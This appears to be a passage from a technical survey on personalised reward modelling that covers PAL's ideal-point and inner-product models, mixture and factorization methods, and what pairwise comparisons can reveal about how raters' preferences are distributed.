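Chen and colleagues do this in PAL, with mixed membership. They also deal with a problem that the voting model avoids, because the positions of the responses are unknown. An embedding gives every response a position, but it may place two responses of nearly equal quality far apart if their topics differ greatly. Chen and colleagues think it is too strong to assume that we know which distance matches people's sense of similarity, so they learn the distance.

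They made two versions, and PAL-A is the one that uses distances. It has three parts:

- **A map $f$, which all raters share.** It takes the embeddings of a prompt and a response together and turns them into a point in a new space. In the small version, $f$ is a neural network with two layers on top of an existing model that stays fixed. In the large version, training changes the existing model as well.
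- **$K$ prototypes $p_1, \dots, p_K$, also shared.** They are ideal points in the original embedding space and pass through the same map.
- **$K$ weights $w_1^{(i)}, \dots, w_K^{(i)}$ for each rater $i$.** They blend the prototypes into the rater's ideal point $a^{(i)}$, as in the first section.

The score of response $x$ to prompt $c$ for rater $i$ is then

$$-\left\|f(x;c) - f(a^{(i)})\right\|^2$$

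Chen and colleagues leave out the minus sign and call the distance itself the reward, so in their formulas the smaller number wins.

Training goes as follows:

1. Set the map, the prototypes and every rater's weights to random values.
2. Draw a random batch of comparisons, from any mixture of raters.
3. For each comparison, compute the rater's ideal point from the current weights and prototypes, then its squared distance from each of the two responses in the new space.
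4. Compute a loss that is large when the response the rater rejected is the nearer one. With the logistic loss, minimising it is the same as maximising the Bradley–Terry likelihood.
5. Adjust the map, the prototypes and the weights together to reduce the loss, and go back to the second step until it stops improving.

Raters have no hidden type, so there are no type probabilities to compute. Every answer helps train the shared map and prototypes, but only a rater's own answers change that rater's weights. This division makes sense if people broadly agree on which responses are similar but disagree about which they like. If they disagree about similarity too, the shared map is wrong for some of them.

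When $f$ is linear, blending has a simple interpretation. A linear map stretches some directions of the embedding and shrinks others, so differences that raters ignore can shrink to nothing. It also sends the weighted average of the prototypes to the weighted average of their images. Because the weights add up to one, the identity from earlier gives

$$-\left\|f(x) - f(a^{(i)})\right\|^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k^{(i)}\left(-\left\|f(x) - f(p_k)\right\|^2\right) + \text{constant}$$

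where the constant is the same for all responses. A rater's score is therefore a weighted average of the scores that the prototypes would give. With prototypes at 0 and 2 and equal weights, the averages for A, B and C are −2, −1 and −2, so B comes first although neither prototype ranks it first. With a curved map the equation is only approximate, because the image of a blend may lie some way from the blend of the images.

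### Fitting a new rater

For a new rater, Chen and colleagues keep the map and the prototypes fixed and learn only the $K$ weights. The weights add up to one, so with two prototypes there is only one number to estimate. Before the rater has answered anything, the model can use the average of the existing raters' weights. In one test on summaries, 20 answers per new rater were enough to predict new raters' choices about as well as existing raters' choices, though the raters in that test differed only in whether they preferred long or short summaries.

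For the rater in the table, with fixed prototypes at 0 and 2 and a map that changes nothing, the weights that make the three answers most probable are 0.29 on the prototype at 0 and 0.71 on the prototype at 2. They place the rater at about 1.4, and the chance of choosing B over C again rises from 29% to 54%. The 0.97 from expectation-maximization is the probability that the rater is at 2. The 0.71 instead describes the rater's position, and it doesn't show how sure we should be of that position, because three hundred answers might produce the same weight as these three.

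The weights also can't place a rater outside the range of the prototypes. Someone whose ideal point is 3, who wants far more detail than C offers, is placed at 2. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding or updating prototypes as new people arrive.

Sun and colleagues raise a similar objection to any fixed set of reward models. They try to infer a new rater's weights by giving a transformer (the kind of neural network behind language models) the rater's answers as examples. They prove that this can fail even with unlimited answers, and conclude that the model also needs the rater's response time for each choice. But the proof covers only a transformer with a single, simplified layer. Ordinary logistic regression recovers the weights from the same answers if the features are known and varied enough, so the obstacle seems to be the network rather than the pairwise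 feedback. Response times may still be useful when answers are few.

### PAL-B: from distances to inner products

In PAL-A, a rater has the same ideal point for every prompt, but most people want a short answer to "What is the capital of Peru?" and a longer one to a question about their medication. PAL-A can allow for this only if the map learns to place responses by whether they are long *for that prompt*.

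PAL-B builds the dependence in. Its prototypes are functions $g_1, \dots, g_K$ that turn a prompt $c$ into a point, and the map $f$ reads only the response. Rater $i$'s blend and score are

$$z^{(i)}(c) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k^{(i)} g_k(c), \qquad \text{score} = f(x)\cdot z^{(i)}(c)$$

The score is now an inner product, which is largest when $f(x)$ points in the same direction as $z^{(i)}(c)$. Chen and colleagues print a formula in which the smaller inner product wins, as if it were a distance. This doesn't affect the fit, because training can reverse the direction of every $g_k$.

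The quadratic penalty seems to have disappeared, but $f$ places every response on a sphere of radius 1, where $\|f(x)\|^2$ is always 1 and cancels from every comparison. Writing $z$ for the rater's blend,

$$\|f(x)-z\|^2 = 1 + \|z\|^2 - 2f(x)\cdot z$$

so the response with the largest inner product is also the nearest. Massimino and Davenport make the same point about recommender systems: on a sphere, the ideal-point model can match a model with linear weights. PAL-B is therefore still an ideal-point model, on a curved surface.

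PAL-B can still penalize a response for too much detail if $f$ has learned to map levels of detail onto a curve. For example, if $f$ places A, B and C on a circle at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, a rater whose direction is 45 degrees scores them 0.71, 1 and 0.71 and prefers B. PAL-B has to learn this behaviour from the data, whereas PAL-A has it built into its formula, at least in the space that $f$ creates.

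Blending also works differently. A rater halfway between prototypes at opposite ends of a line prefers the middle, but when the prototypes are opposite points on a sphere, their blend is zero and every response gets the same score. Under PAL-B, that rater would therefore appear indifferent, although they may firmly prefer moderation. Chen and colleagues still recommend PAL-B as the default because it suits systems that answer many kinds of prompt and worked reliably in their experiments. PAL-A performed comparably in most settings but could take more engineering to train.

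### Types without positions

A mixture of raters can be modeled without a space. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gives each type its own complete reward model and fits the models by hard expectation-maximization, which assigns each rater entirely to the type that makes the rater's answers most probable, then retrains each reward model on the answers of the raters assigned to it. In our example, the first two answers were equally probable under both types, so after those answers this method would have to break a tie. After the third, it would assign the rater entirely to the type at 2.

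Chakraborty and colleagues tested the fitting algorithm on 60 raters simulated by GPT-4, drawn from two groups with different preferences. After four rounds, the algorithm had sorted all of them correctly. Assigning each rater entirely to one group does little harm when the groups are that distinct, but real raters may lie anywhere between them.

The other drawback is that a type with few raters has few answers to train its reward model on, and the larger types' answers don't help train it, even on matters where everyone agrees. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) addresses this by giving each group its own weights on top of a shared feature extractor. The method thus returns to personal weights on shared features, the form that the ideal-point identity leads to. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) applies expectation-maximization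 to direct preference optimisation, and so trains a separate AI system for each type without training reward models.

*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) doesn't use raters' identifiers. Its model draws a new type for every comparison, with probabilities that depend on the prompt, so the sum over types moves inside the product over answers. The model can therefore be fitted to the many datasets that don't record who answered, but it doesn't assume that a person who preferred brevity in one comparison will prefer it in the next. The types also may not correspond to groups of people. Shen and colleagues built some of their training data from responses rated on several criteria, turning each criterion's ratings into pairwise answers and pooling the results. A type fitted to such data could correspond to a criterion, such as coherence, that the same person values only on some occasions.

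### Personal blends of shared rewards

Several reward models from 2025 and 2026 keep PAL's division between shared parts and personal weights but give up distances. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) train a set of basis reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_B$ on everyone's answers and score a response for rater $i$ by

$$\sum_{b=1}^{B} w_b^{(i)} R_b(x, c)$$

The weights are non-negative and add to one, as in PAL, and a new rater again needs only a new set of weights. Bose and colleagues point out that PAL-B is a special case of this formula. PAL-A is also a special case when its map is linear, because a rater's score is then a weighted average of the prototypes' scores.

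Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, allow any weights, including negative ones, so a rater can dislike what a base function rewards. LoRe's weights can't be negative, so it would need another base function that rewards the opposite. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues present their linear combination as a different structure from PAL's ideal points, but an ideal-point model in $d$ dimensions is also a linear combination. Its $d+1$ base functions are the coordinates and $\|x\|^2$, and every rater has the same weight on $\|x\|^2$. This restriction means the model needs less data if liking does fall with distance from an ideal point, but otherwise it forces the wrong shape on people's preferences.

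The greater freedom has drawbacks. Shenfeld and colleagues note that their factorization isn't unique, because combinations of the base functions, with the weights adjusted to compensate, give the same predictions. A single base function therefore needn't correspond to anything a rater would recognise. Training from random starting values was also unstable, so they start from a standard matrix decomposition of the table of answers, which has a row for each rater and a column for each pair, and they penalise large weights. They assume that several raters have judged each prompt, which isn't true of many datasets.

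They also make more use than PAL does of a company's freedom to choose the pairs, which an election researcher could match only by inventing candidates. After each answer, they look for the difference between two responses that would leave the rater's preference most uncertain, given the weights that are still plausible. A language model then writes a pair with that difference. They report that 10 to 20 questions chosen this way are enough to estimate a new rater's weights.

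Real datasets often have fewer answers per person than that. Raters in PRISM had only 5.7 conversations each on average, according to Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. They criticise PAL, LoRe and reward factorization for reducing each rater to a single set of weights, however few answers the rater has given. Their own model represents each rater and each base reward by a bell curve, and the rater's curve narrows as answers accumulate. A base reward gets more weight the closer its curve is to the rater's. The model therefore uses distance again, but between raters and base rewards instead of between raters and responses. A neural network computes a new rater's curve directly from the answers, without a separate round of fitting.

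## What can pairwise answers reveal about the distribution of ideal points?

Suppose a company can question as many raters as it likes, but asks each only one question and doesn't record who answered. It knows where every response lies in the issue space, and each rater always picks the response nearer to their ideal point. The distribution of ideal points is identifiable if unlimited data of this kind would determine it uniquely. Even under these assumptions, the distribution is only sometimes identifiable, and the published theorems seem at first to contradict one another.

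### On a line, shares are enough

On a line, raters whose ideal points are to the left of a pair's midpoint $m$ choose the left response. The share who choose it is therefore the proportion of ideal points below $m$, which is $F(m)$, where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the ideal points.

In the example with responses A, B and C at 0, 1 and 2, sixty percent of raters had ideal points at 0 and forty percent at 2. The shorter response won 60% of the answers for every pair, so $F(0.5) = F(1) = F(1.5) = 0.6$. Since $F$ does not rise between 0.5 and 1.5, nobody's ideal point lies there. Sixty percent of raters are below 0.5 and forty percent are above 1.5. Under the ideal-point model, these three shares therefore show two separate camps, even if answers from the same rater aren't linked, whereas the Bradley–Terry fit described a typical rater who wavers.

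This depends on the responses' positions. If raters could rank the responses in any order, the three shares would also fit a population in which 20% rank them A, B, C, 40% rank them B, A, C, and 40% rank them C, A, B. No ideal point on this line allows the order C, A, B, because it puts B last.

Tatli, Chen and Vinayak (2024), in *Learning Populations of Preferences via Pairwise Comparison Queries*, prove the general result for one answer per person. If $T$ pairs have different bisectors, they cut the line into $T+1$ intervals, and subtracting neighbouring values of $F$ gives the share of raters in each. With a finite sample the observed shares contain errors, so Tatli and colleagues look for the interval shares that fit them best by least squares. If $n$ raters answer each pair, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the total variation distance between the estimate and the truth is at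 most

$$\frac{\sqrt{T+1}}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\log(4T/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Total variation distance is the largest error in the estimated share of raters over all sets of intervals. For three pairs, about 1,100 raters per pair are enough to keep this distance below five percentage points with 95% confidence.

Unlike the precinct model, this method does not assume a bell curve. It cannot show where raters lie within an interval, but adding bisectors makes the intervals narrower. A choice among several options supplies several bisectors at once. Merlo and de Paula (2015), in *Identification and Estimation of Preference Distributions When Voters Are Ideological*, point out that an election with $n$ candidates on a line gives $n-1$ points on $F$, one for each pair of neighbouring candidates.

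### In a plane, a fixed list of pairs is not enough

Suppose responses differ in formality as well as detail. Let $x$ be a response's detail and $y$ its formality, both measured from an average response at $(0,0)$. In the matched population, half of the raters have ideal points at $(1,1)$ and want more of both than average, and half have ideal points at $(-1,-1)$ and want less of both. In the crossed population, half are at $(1,-1)$ and half at $(-1,1)$, so the raters who want more detail want less formality.

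| Pair of responses | Bisector | Matched: share choosing the second response | Crossed: share choosing the second response |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(-1,0)$ or $(1,0)$ | $x=0$ | 50% | 50% |
| $(0,-1)$ or $(0,1)$ | $y=0$ | 50% | 50% |
| $(-2,-1)$ or $(2,1)$ | $2x+y=0$ | 50% | 50% |
| $(0,0)$ or $(1,1)$ | $x+y=1$ | 50% | 0% |

Pairs that differ only in detail cannot separate the two populations, wherever their bisector lies, because half the raters in each population have $x=1$ and half have $x=-1$. The same is true of pairs that differ only in formality. In the last row, the raters at $(1,1)$ choose the response at their ideal point, but the crossed raters all choose the average response because they have $x+y=0$.

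Adding a diagonal pair solves this problem, but different populations can still give the same answers. A third population, with half of the raters at $(3,-1)$ and half at $(-1,1)$, gives 50% in every row of the table, as the matched population does. A fifth pair could distinguish these two populations, but other populations would then match on all five pairs.

Tatli and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, the share of raters in each region is not identifiable in general. For example, ten pairs give ten lines, which can cut the plane into as many as 56 regions. The answers supply only one equation per pair, and the regions' shares must add up to 100%, so there are 11 equations for 56 unknowns.

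Assuming that a population has only a few types is not enough to identify it, since the matched and crossed populations have two types each. Tatli and colleagues find special cases in which such a population is identifiable. For example, suppose every rater wants more detail than average and half want more formality. A unanimous answer means that no rater's ideal point lies on the other side of its bisector, so the two low-detail quadrants are empty and the other two each hold half the raters.

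Even when pairwise answers don't identify the share of raters in each region, they limit what it can be. If 80% of raters want more detail and 70% want more formality, between 50% and 70% must want both. Tatli and colleagues derive such bounds for any set of bisectors. With the detail and formality pairs alone, the share who want more of both is bounded between 0% and 50% for both the matched and crossed populations, so the bounds can't distinguish them.

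To get a single estimate, Tatli and colleagues assume that neighbouring regions hold similar shares of raters. With the same two pairs and quadrants of equal size, the estimate would be 25% of raters in each quadrant for both populations, which is wrong for both. Their error bound accounts for this kind of error with a term that stays the same however many raters answer.

Linked answers are a better remedy. If each rater compares both the detail pair and the formality pair, the company sees which quadrant the rater is in. With ten bisectors in the plane, two answers per rater are still enough if different raters cover all 45 combinations of two pairs. The ten single shares, the 45 joint shares and the total then give 56 equations, just enough to determine the share of raters in each of the 56 regions. By the same argument, $d$ dimensions require $d$ linked answers per rater.

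### Pairs that vary continuously

If a company can write its own responses instead of using a fixed list, it can pick a direction, such as equal increases in detail and formality, and show raters pairs that differ only in that direction. The bisectors of these pairs are parallel lines. Moving both responses together along the direction slides the bisector across the plane, so the share of raters who choose each response at each position shows how raters are distributed along that direction, just as it does on a line. The company can then repeat this for other directions.

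Once it has done this for every direction, the distribution of ideal points is determined, because the distributions of all the one-dimensional projections of a random vector together determine the distribution of the vector. Harald Cramér and Herman Wold published this theorem in 1936. The proof uses the characteristic function of the ideal points, $\mathbb{E}[e^{i\,t\cdot u}]$, which determines the distribution of $u$. Its value at $t$ depends only on the distribution of the projection of $u$ onto the direction of $t$, so the distributions of all the projections determine the whole function. The matched and crossed populations have the same projections onto the two axes but different projections onto the diagonal, where the matched raters fall at two separate points and the crossed raters all fall at zero.

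Merlo and de Paula use this theorem to prove that vote shares identify the distribution of voters' ideal points, without assuming the distribution has a particular shape. The proof also covers voters who care more about one dimension than another, as long as all voters use the same weights. The vote shares identify those weights too. A researcher who assumed the wrong weights would draw each bisector through the right midpoint at the wrong angle. Merlo and de Paula show that no distribution of ideal points could then match the shares for all pairs of candidates.

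The result needs several assumptions:

- As in the precinct model, every voter chooses the nearest candidate and the researcher knows where the candidates are. An AI company has only embeddings to go on.
- Candidates' positions vary continuously over the whole space. If the same candidates stood everywhere, there would be only one set of bisectors.
- Ideal points have a density, which excludes a finite mixture in which everyone of one type shares a single point. Merlo and de Paula conjecture that the result extends to such mixtures. The Cramér–Wold theorem does not require a density, so the extension looks safe at least when the weights are known.
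- Candidates' positions are independent of voters' ideal points, once the researcher has allowed for recorded characteristics such as age and employment.

Independence requires that the pairs a rater sees not depend on what the rater wants. Suppose half of the raters are at 0 and half at 2 on the scale of detail, and a company's system shows each rater responses close to their taste. Raters at 0 see a pair with its bisector at 0.5, and raters at 2 see a pair with its bisector at 2.5. Everyone chooses the less detailed response. An analyst who assumed independence would conclude that $F(0.5) = 1$ and place every rater below 0.5. If the system instead chose pairs based on something the company had recorded, such as the rater's country, the analyst could avoid this mistake by analyzing each country separately.

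Merlo and de Paula's theorem is consistent with the one by Tatli and colleagues, because ruling out every wrong distribution takes infinitely many pairs. Any real dataset has only finitely many. Merlo and de Paula applied their method to the 1999 European Parliament elections, using data from 693 electoral precincts in ten countries and each party's position on a left–right scale and on European integration. They filled the gaps between bisectors by fitting a flexible but smooth density, a squared polynomial multiplied by a bell curve. The fine detail of such an estimate therefore comes partly from the assumption of smoothness.

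### Why the offset matters

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) gives a less favourable result for one answer per rater, even though the company can ask about every possible direction. In its model, a rater scores a response $x$ by the weighted sum $w\cdot x$, with no quadratic term, and every rater's weight vector $w$ has length one. A single anonymous answer from each rater identifies the average of these vectors but not their spread.

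The average is identifiable because a rater prefers $p$ to $q$ whenever $p-q$ points less than 90 degrees away from $w$. The directions a rater favours fill the hemisphere centred on $w$, so their average points along $w$. If the company asks about random directions and averages the ones raters favour, it gets the population's average weights multiplied by a known constant.

The spread is not identifiable because raters with opposite weights cancel out. A rater with weights $w$ and another with weights $-w$ disagree about every pair, so together they add one answer to each side. If we treat the points of the matched and crossed populations as weights, each population consists entirely of such opposites, so it splits 50 to 50 on every pair. A population with weights spread evenly in all directions would also split 50 to 50.

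One answer per rater reveals more than the average of the weights. The proof by Ge and colleagues also shows that it identifies all the odd moments of the weights (averages of products of one, three, five or another odd number of them). This amounts to knowing, for every direction, how many more raters have weights pointing that way than the opposite way, but not how many raters with opposite weights cancel each other out.

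Why, then, can one answer identify the whole distribution in Merlo and de Paula's model? A rater with ideal point $u$ prefers $p$ to $q$ when

$$2u\cdot(p-q) > \|p\|^2 - \|q\|^2$$

whereas a rater with linear weights $w$ prefers $p$ when $w\cdot(p-q) > 0$. The right-hand side of the ideal-point condition is an offset, which the company can change by moving both responses together. Without it, every dividing line passes through the origin. The first three bisectors in the table do so, and they all fail to separate the matched and crossed populations. The bisector that succeeds, $x+y=1$, misses the origin.

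The result on opposites also implies that one answer from each rater identifies the distribution. An ideal-point rater also has a linear score, with weights $2u$ on the coordinates and $-1$ on the extra feature $\|x\|^2$. The opposite rater would have weights $-2u$ and $+1$, and would prefer responses further from $u$. The ideal-point model has no such raters, so if there are raters in a direction, their number minus the number in the opposite direction is the number of raters in that direction.

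This matters for the choice between PAL-A and PAL-B. PAL-B places every response on a sphere, so the offset vanishes and raters can have opposites. Anonymous answers to single pairs could not show how many opposites there are. PAL-B avoids this problem only because it uses answers linked by rater.

Two linked answers, meaning two from the same rater, are enough in the linear model too. If a company asks each rater whether they want more detail and whether they want more formality, the matched raters answer yes to both or no to both, and the crossed raters say yes to one and no to the other. Ge and colleagues prove that two linked answers identify the entire distribution of weights, not just its spread. The second answer supplies the even moments, which were missing. Any product of an even number of weights can be split into two products that each have an odd number of weights, and a company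 can estimate the average of the full product by combining two answers from the same rater.

They also prove that one graded answer per rater is enough. The rater reports whether they prefer $p$ to $q$ by more than some threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1, so the condition becomes $w\cdot(p-q) \geq \tau$ and the threshold acts as an offset. The result holds for almost every value of $\tau$, and for every value if the company wants only the average and the spread. Anthropic collected this kind of information with its eight-point scale. However, the theorem assumes that a strong preference means the same thing to every rater.

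The claim that one answer identifies the average also depends on an assumption about how strongly raters feel. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that the average reward cannot be learned from anonymous answers. Suppose 60% of raters slightly prefer short answers and 40% strongly prefer long ones. The average reward may favour long answers, but raters who make no errors would make the same choices if both groups felt equally strongly. Ge and colleagues avoid the problem by giving every rater's weights the same length, which assumes that raters don't differ in how much they care.

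### Rankings without positions, and choices among three

Several results about mixtures of rankings look more pessimistic because they don't use positions. In the Mallows model, each type of rater has a central ranking, and other rankings become less likely the more pairs they reverse. If half of a population has one central ranking, the other half has its exact reverse, and both halves are equally noisy, then answers to every pair split 50 to 50. Any other ranking and its reverse would give the same result. Tatli and colleagues cite earlier work that found that pairwise comparisons do not identify even a two-type mixture of Mallows models.

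Pairwise answers reveal somewhat more under a two-type mixture of Bradley–Terry models. According to Tatli and colleagues, *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) shows that pairwise comparisons identify such a mixture except for certain sets of parameters. Five responses give ten pairs, and the mixture has nine unknowns: four score differences for each type and the share of one type. Identification depends on the exact shape of the logistic function, whereas in the ideal-point model it depends on positions. The exceptions include mixtures of two equally common types with opposite scores, where every pair again splits evenly.

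Chidambaram and colleagues use the same kind of example to make a stronger claim. They suppose that raters have linear weights and a Bradley–Terry link, with weights $w$ for half of them and $-w$ for the other half. Because these raters split 50 to 50 on every pair, Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that pairwise comparisons are "fundamentally insufficient" for learning diverse preferences and that companies should ask raters to choose among three responses.

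A choice among three does carry the missing information. Let A, B and C again lie at 0, 1 and 2, with half of the raters putting a weight of $b$ on detail and half a weight of $-b$. Pairs reveal nothing about $b$. When raters choose among all three, the share who pick B, the middle response, is

$$\frac{1}{e^{-b} + 1 + e^{b}}$$

The share of people who choose the compromise falls as the two camps disagree more strongly. It is 33% if $b$ is 0 and everyone is indifferent, 24% if $b$ is 1, and 5% if $b$ is 3.

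For the general case, Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a theorem Fox, Kim and colleagues proved in 2012 for the random-coefficients logit, a model economists use to study consumers with different tastes. Under this theorem, one choice per person among at least three options identifies the distribution of weights if the options' features vary freely in a region around zero and are independent of the weights, and if extreme weights are rare enough.

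A third option is necessary only in the case Chidambaram and colleagues analyse, where each rater gives one answer and there is no offset. Ge and colleagues show that two linked pairwise answers would also identify the distribution, and single answers from raters with ideal points would do so if the offset varied. Chidambaram and colleagues also prove that many pairwise answers from one rater identify that rater's weights, as long as the differences between the responses' features point in enough directions. *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (2020) gives a similar condition for a single model without types. Chidambaram and colleagues object that a realistic reward model has so many features that each rater would have to answer a very large number of questions. Identifying one rater's weights exactly does require that many, but learning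 the distribution of weights across a population takes far fewer answers from each rater.

They tested the third option on simulated raters with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each rater gave one answer. The best of the resulting models predicted the opposite personalities' preferences 58% of the time after training on choices among three, compared with 52% and 55% after training on pairs. For the remaining personality, accuracy fell from 65% to 63%. Models trained with the true personalities known reached 71% to 77%, so most of the gap remained even with the third option. A choice among three also contains more information than a choice between two, whether or not the types are identifiable, and this may explain some of the gain.

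### Adding noise

If raters sometimes choose the response that is further away, the shares no longer equal the proportions on each side of the bisector. Suppose two responses are a distance $\delta$ apart in direction $v$, where $v$ has length one, and have their midpoint at $m$. With a random error $\varepsilon$ in the comparison of squared distances, the rater prefers the response further along $v$ when

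$$v\cdot u + \frac{\varepsilon}{2\delta} > v\cdot m$$

Moving the midpoint now traces the distribution of the sum of $v\cdot u$ and an error. If the company knows the error's distribution, it can still recover the distribution of $v\cdot u$. The characteristic function of a sum of independent quantities is the product of their characteristic functions, so the company can divide by the error's characteristic function, which is never zero for logistic errors, to get the characteristic function of $v\cdot u$.

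The ideal points are therefore still identifiable when the size of the noise is known, but the fine structure of their distribution is hard to estimate. The division magnifies sampling errors, and the magnification grows exponentially as the structure gets finer. For waves in the distribution about six times as long as the scale of the error, the factor is 3.7. It is 43 for waves half as long and about 660 for waves a third as long. A company could reduce the noise by comparing responses that are further apart, since the error in the formula is divided by $2\delta$. This works only if raters make fewer mistakes when the responses are very different, which may not be true of careless raters.

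Ge and colleagues extend their theorems to noisy answers. Two linked answers still identify the distribution of weights under the Bradley–Terry model, but estimating it takes more raters. In three dimensions, when the weight vectors and the differences between responses have length one, their bound for the average implies about ten times as many raters as without noise.

Random answers can also look like disagreement. In the example on the line, the three shares of 60% came from two camps. The same shares would arise if 20% of raters wanted the bare answer and the other 80% had no preference and picked at random. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) distinguishes lasting differences among people from views that a forced choice conceals. Linked answers help here too, because 60% of raters would choose both A over B and B over C if there were two camps, but only 40% would if most raters were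 indifferent. The company could also let raters say they have no preference.

### How many answers are enough?

Identifiability assumes unlimited data, so an identifiable distribution may still take too much data to estimate in practice. In the linear model with $d$ dimensions, Ge and colleagues show that estimating the average weights to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ raters, with one answer each. With 1,000 dimensions and an error of 0.1, that is 100,000 raters, ignoring the constant in the bound. Estimating the second moments, which describe the spread, takes only slightly more raters if each gives two linked answers.

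Finer features of the distribution require far more data. The averages and second moments could not distinguish the matched population, with its two camps, from a single bell curve stretched along the same diagonal, so a company would need higher moments. The upper bound on the number of raters needed for the $k$-th moment grows as $d^{\lceil k/2 \rceil}$ when each rater gives $k$ answers, but as $(d+1)^{3k+2}$ when each gives only two. For the fourth moment in ten dimensions, these factors are 100 and about 400 trillion. A better method might need far fewer raters than either bound, but a company that wants to know whether its raters form camps would do well to ask each of them more than two questions.

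The company needs many answers from a rater to locate that rater's ideal point. Tatli and colleagues put the number at order $d\log(d/\varepsilon)$ for an error of $\varepsilon$, which is thousands of answers if the embedding has 1,000 dimensions. *One for All* (2022) treats a harder case, in which the raters share an unknown way of measuring distance. It replaces each ideal point with a suitable multiple of that point, which turns the comparisons into linear equations, so answers from all raters help determine the shared distance. Estimating each rater's ideal point still requires that rater's own answers.

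Chen and colleagues prove bounds for PAL that appear much more promising. In these bounds, the number of answers needed per rater is of order $K$, the number of prototypes, instead of order $D$, the number of dimensions, because raters share the prototypes. With 1,000 dimensions and 500 raters, separate ideal points would require 500,000 numbers. Five shared prototypes require 5,000 numbers, plus four weights for each rater, for a total of 7,000, or 14 per rater.

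However, these bounds concern how well the model predicts raters' choices between responses like those in the training data, and don't guarantee that it finds the raters' ideal points. As with voters beyond the outermost bisector, a rater at 3 and a rater at 30 on the scale of detail give the same answers if every bisector lies between 0.5 and 1.5. A model that places both of them at 2 predicts their choices on such pairs perfectly and would go wrong only on much longer responses.

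The prototypes are even harder to recover. Suppose we knew every rater's ideal point, and all of them lay between 0 and 2. Prototypes at 0 and 2 could produce these points, but so could prototypes at −1 and 3. A rater at 0.5 would have weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on the prototypes at 0 and 2, or 0.625 and 0.375 on those at −1 and 3. Both versions make the same predictions for every pair of responses, so we couldn't tell them apart with any number of pairwise answers. A developer therefore can't treat a prototype as the view of a real group without evidence that some raters hold it.

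The gap between prediction and recovery exists even for a single rater with linear weights. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions from Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) prove that a learner who receives randomly drawn pairs can efficiently learn to predict new answers, but for many distributions of pairs cannot recover the weights, even when the answers contain no errors. For example, if nearly all the pairs differ mainly in detail, the weight on formality hardly affects the predictions, so the answers hardly constrain it. They also prove that a learner who chooses the pairs can recover the weights efficiently. Similarly, a company could tell the rater at 3 from the rater at 30 by showing them responses at 10 and 20.

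## How well do fitted mixtures recover the preferences of real raters?

Mixtures predict preferences very well when researchers decide what each simulated rater wants and generate the answers to match. On choices made by real people, they have so far predicted little better than a single shared reward, and sometimes worse.

### PAL on planted preferences

Chen and colleagues began with simulated raters. They drew responses and prototypes from normal distributions, placed each rater at a blend of the prototypes, and had each rater always choose the nearer response. PAL-A, the version that scores responses by distance, located the prototypes and raters accurately in a two-dimensional test. Its accuracy on held-out choices was about seven percentage points higher with several prototypes than with one, which gives every rater the same reward. Forty answers from a new rater were enough to predict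 that rater's choices about as well as those of the raters in the training data.

PAL-A had every advantage here, because its own formula had produced the answers, though answers alone do not determine the prototypes.

For a test on text, Chen and colleagues used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries. They replaced the original workers' choices with a rule under which a majority of raters always prefer the longer summary and a minority always prefer the shorter one. The main competing method was P-DPO, a form of direct preference optimisation that sorts raters into clusters.

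| Model | Accuracy, raters in the training data | Accuracy, new raters |
|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation, same for everyone | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| P-DPO with five clusters | 91.1% | 54.6% |
| PAL-B, small version | 79.5% | 74.7% |
| PAL-B, large version | 92.8% | 91.6% |

PAL-B leads P-DPO by less than two points for raters in the training data and by 37 points for new raters. The larger lead arises mainly because PAL-B uses ten answers from each new rater, while P-DPO makes the same predictions for all new raters. Prototypes have little to do with it, since a clustered model could also use those answers to estimate which cluster each rater probably belongs to. With these labels, a single answer shows whether a rater prefers long or short summaries.

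Chen and colleagues also planted preferences in image data. They added colour filters to images from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of people's choices between AI-generated images, with one group of raters preferring red tones and another preferring blue. When there were as many filtered pairs as original ones, PAL-B predicted 95.2% of choices and a shared reward predicted 75.4%.

Without the filters, most of this advantage disappears. On people's real choices in the second version of Pick-a-Pic, PAL-B scored 70.0% and PickScore, a shared reward, scored 68.0%. Both had trained on the first version, and the comparison leaves out test pairs that PickScore had already seen. On the first version's own test set, PickScore was slightly ahead, by 71.9% to 71.1%. Chen and colleagues report that PAL beats the earlier models even with $K = 1$, when a single prototype gives every rater the same reward, so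 the two-point gain is not evidence of personalisation. Chen and colleagues suspect that the data contain little disagreement, partly because datasets of this kind often come with strict rubrics and partly because a few users supplied much of the data.

All these figures for text and images come from PAL-B, which scores responses by inner products on a sphere. Chen and colleagues also ran PAL-A, the literal ideal-point model, on the first version of Pick-a-Pic. It scored 69.3%, nearly two points below PAL-B and more than two below PickScore. PAL-A thus did best in simulations that followed its assumptions.

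### Recovering a distribution from single answers

Predicting a rater's next choice is a different task from finding how preferences are distributed across a population. Tatli and colleagues tried to find this distribution from real preferences, using one answer per rater.

Their simplest test used data from 48 people who had each compared all 666 pairs of 37 colours. This was enough data to estimate each person's ideal point and use the results as a reference. They put the colours on a line, picked five of them, and for each of the ten pairs drew between 100 and 100,000 people at random, with repeats, using one answer per draw. From these answers they estimated the share of people whose ideal points lay in each interval of the line, and compared it with the reference. The test mainly checks the sampling theory, because even the largest samples represent only 48 people.

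For a harder test, Tatli and colleagues had six thousand workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compare five shoes in all ten pairs. They used some workers' complete sets of answers to estimate the share of people in each region of the issue space. They then tried to reconstruct those shares from one answer by each of the remaining workers. For comparison, they fitted a mixture of two Mallows types, which ignores the shoes' positions.

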